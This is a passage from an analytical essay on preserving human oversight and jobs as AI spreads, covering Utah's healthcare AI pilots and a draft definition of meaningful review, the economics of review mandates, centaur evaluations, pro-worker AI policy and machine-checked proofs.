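Doctors had to push for a role in supervising these pilots. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) reports that 11 of the 14 members of Utah's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter of concern about an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic used AI to renew prescriptions. The state declined to suspend that pilot, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Nolla met the board before its pilot began, and a physician the board chose will oversee the reviews.

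In November, Utah's AI office posted a draft law that defines review much more strictly. As Nonalgorithmic summarizes it, *meaningful review* means that a licensed clinician judges each patient's result individually before the patient receives it, and can change or reject it. Checking a sample doesn't count, and neither does checking afterward, confirming that a form is complete, or letting the output go ahead unless a clinician objects. Review also doesn't count if the clinician has too many outputs, too little time or too little information to judge the one at hand.

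By this definition, only Nolla's first stage can include meaningful review. The draft would allow systems without meaningful review only under temporary agreements like Nolla's. If such a system acts before a clinician has reviewed its output, patients could sue whoever controls it for malpractice, as they could sue a doctor. The draft defines meaningful review precisely, and Green found no precise definition in any of the 41 oversight policies he surveyed. The state is still collecting comments, so the text may change.

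### When a requirement survives competition

Most of these laws are too new to show which kinds of requirement last. If the selection argument is right, a requirement will last only if it removes the advantage a firm would gain by dropping its human coordinator.

Suppose a market report costs a consultancy €900 plus €600 for the analyst's work, and clients care only about price. If every competitor must employ an analyst, they all charge about €1,500, and none can undercut the others by removing the analyst. Clients may order fewer reports, but the analyst's role survives. If some competitors are exempt, they can charge €900.

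Now suppose that 70 of every 100 reports go to clients at home and 30 to clients abroad. Leaving aside any fall in orders, the number of reports that still involve an analyst depends on whom the rule covers:

| Whom the rule covers | Home clients | Clients abroad | Reports with an analyst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every firm in the world | Keep the analyst | Keep the analyst | 100 |
| Every firm that sells to home clients | Keep the analyst | Buy cheaper reports without one | 70 |
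| Only firms based at home | Buy from exempt foreign firms | Buy from exempt foreign firms | 0 |

A rule that covers only domestic firms is the worst of these, because it moves the work abroad without preserving any human coordination. The EU's AI Act avoids this mistake by applying to companies anywhere in the world that place AI systems on the EU market, as the law firm Cooley notes. It can't protect European firms that sell to clients elsewhere, though, and European manufacturers that pay more for inputs still have to compete with those that don't. Health care is easier to protect, since most patients see a local doctor and their insurer needs the state's permission to operate.

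A rule that covers every rival must also be hard to break unnoticed. A consultancy that keeps the analyst's signature but skips the review saves up to €600 per report. If an inspector catches 1% of skipped reviews, the fine has to exceed €60,000 to make cheating unprofitable. If the firm must keep records that let the inspector catch 20%, a fine of just over €3,000 is enough. Washington requires insurers to report how many requests they deny with the help of AI, and Maryland's insurance commissioner can investigate a sharp rise in denials. Denial counts can help regulators spot suspicious results, but they don't show how carefully anyone read a case.

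A rule that requires only a signature is cheap to follow, so it will probably last, but it won't preserve much oversight. Firms whose reviewers sign fastest have the lowest costs, so competition favors quick signing. A doctor who signs 400 denials in an eight-hour day spends an average of 72 seconds on each. Under Utah's draft, rushed reviews would not count, but a regulator would still have to decide how much time is too little. Caseload limits and tests with planted errors would be easier to enforce.

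Even a well-designed rule requiring human review needs political support to last. Nolla's app costs about $5 a month and its custom-mixed medicines about $50, while a visit to a dermatologist costs $150 to $300. Patients who have to pay the difference have a reason to oppose the rule, as do companies that want to sell them the cheaper service. The rule is therefore more likely to last if human review is cheap, or if people can see what they get for the money.

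### Measuring AI by what people achieve with it

Developers could make human coordinators more valuable if they had an incentive, but they now compete mostly on benchmarks that test AI working alone. In *AI Should Not Be an Imitation Game* (2025), Andreas Haupt and Erik Brynjolfsson propose *centaur evaluations*, in which people and AI solve tasks together and the AI's score is the team's result. They want human labor to stay relevant in the economy. *Position* (2026), by Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, summarizes this proposal and makes a similar one.

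Suppose one model scores 85 on market reports alone and 86 with an analyst. Another scores 80 alone but 90 with an analyst, because it marks doubtful figures and prompts the analyst to decide whether leased bikes count as sales. The second model ranks lower on an ordinary benchmark but higher on a centaur evaluation. To win the centaur evaluation, a developer would have to improve the model's questions and how it reports uncertainty.

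Haupt and Brynjolfsson suggest recruiting people through online work platforms, keeping permanent leaderboards, and running randomized trials to measure how each component affects the team's output. For example, researchers could give half the analysts a model that asks questions and the other half the same model without that feature.

Some evidence suggests that a tool's design matters as much as its accuracy. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues in which people did not always work best with the most accurate AI, because they struggled to predict when it would be wrong. They also cite an experiment on creative work by Chen and Chan, in which non-experts produced work closer to experts' when a language model commented on their writing. When the model wrote the main text instead, experts did worse because they stuck too closely to its draft.

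Kulveit and colleagues would start with software. One group of developers would fix real bugs in public projects alone, a second would work with AI in real time, and a third would hand work to the AI and return to it later. In a fourth group, AI would work alone. Researchers would measure the quality of the work, the time it took, and how often people were right to accept or overrule the AI. They would test the developers without AI before and after the experiment to see whether their skills had improved or faded.

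Trials with people are slow, expensive and hard to repeat exactly. Kulveit and colleagues suggest using AI to simulate human participants in early tests and saving real people for tests of systems close to release. They acknowledge that simulated people probably show too little bias and fatigue, which would make the simulations least reliable for testing oversight.

Centaur evaluations also can't guarantee that the person improves the result. A third model that scores 95 with or without the analyst would win both rankings. An evaluation could instead reward how much the analyst adds to the AI's score, which is zero for this model, but a client would still prefer it because it scores 95. These evaluations can help developers find ways for people to contribute, but they can't make customers pay for people who no longer add anything.

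### The case for AI that complements workers

In *Can We Have Pro-Worker AI?* (2023), Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Simon Johnson argue that society can influence whether companies use AI mainly to replace workers or to help them do more expert work and take on new tasks. They recommend public funding for research on AI that complements workers, and a tax system that doesn't favor equipment and software over employees.

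The tax proposal could save a job when a person and a machine cost about the same. Suppose the €600 for the analyst's work includes €150 in labor taxes, while an AI orchestrator costs €500 and isn't comparably taxed. The consultancy saves €100 by replacing the analyst, even though the analyst's work costs only €450 before tax. If both were taxed equally, it would keep the analyst. But if the orchestrator's price fell to €50, the consultancy would replace the analyst even with equal taxes.

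The argument for public support is that companies, left alone, may automate too much. Kulveit and colleagues cite Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo's warning that focusing too much on replacing workers can hold back productivity as well as wages. A firm may automate a job to save a little money while ignoring a tool that would make its employees far more productive. But governments may be no better at recognizing such tools, and a tool that helps an analyst today may replace the analyst after an upgrade.

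### Machine-checked proofs

Human review is easier to defend when it takes less time. In software, *formal verification* can shorten review by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property. A small, trusted program checks every step of the proof, so the reviewer doesn't have to trust the proof's author. Such proofs used to take a lot of work. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

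AI systems can write such proofs too, which should make them much cheaper. For example, an AI system might prove that a software library (code that other programs use) can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

Proofs could greatly reduce the time a person spends checking an agent's work. Suppose an agent works for ten hours and writes 5,000 lines of code. At 500 lines an hour, a person needs ten hours to read them, so by the fan-out formula one person can manage only two such agents. If a proof covers everything that matters, the person can instead read a 50-line statement of what it establishes. Even if that takes an hour, the same person can manage 11 agents.

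A proof covers only the property someone chose, and people still have to make that choice. A proof that the library can't crash on inputs up to a set size doesn't show that it calculates the right answers, or that it is safe on larger inputs. In the market report, software could prove that the cleaning tool kept every row and converted every price at the rate it was given, even if that rate was last year's. Whether the table needs the current rate, and whether leased bikes count as sales, depends on what the client wants to know.

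Choosing which properties of a program to prove resembles dividing up a job and deciding what to do with the results, which is where people seem most useful. A badly chosen property can make a faulty program look safe. AI can also suggest properties, so a person's advantage is knowing which ones matter. This method wouldn't work for most of a market report, which can't be stated precisely enough to prove.

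### Whether these designs speed up automation

The most serious objection to these designs is that they also make it easier to remove the person. An AI orchestrator can run a proof checker as easily as an analyst can. Utah's physicians produce the evidence of agreement that lets the state reduce their role. Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to publish records of people working with AI and to build AI models that imitate human collaborators. A developer could use both to train a replacement for the human coordinator.

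Supporters can reply that firms will automate anyway, and that automation with proofs is safer than automation without them. This is a good reply to concerns about oversight but not to concerns about employment, because the firm gets more reliable software and still doesn't need the analyst. They can also say that better tools move people toward setting goals and choosing what to prove. That is plausible for now, but will stay true only while people do those things better than AI.

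A more convincing reply combines cheap checking with a legal requirement. Suppose the law requires an analyst and better tools cut the cost of the analyst's work from €600 to €60 per report. An exempt foreign rival that charges €900 is then about 6% cheaper instead of 40% cheaper, and a firm that fakes its reviews saves a tenth as much. The requirement becomes easier to enforce, and clients have less reason to oppose it. But each report now provides a tenth as much work for analysts, so the consultancies would have to sell ten times as many reports to employ the same number.
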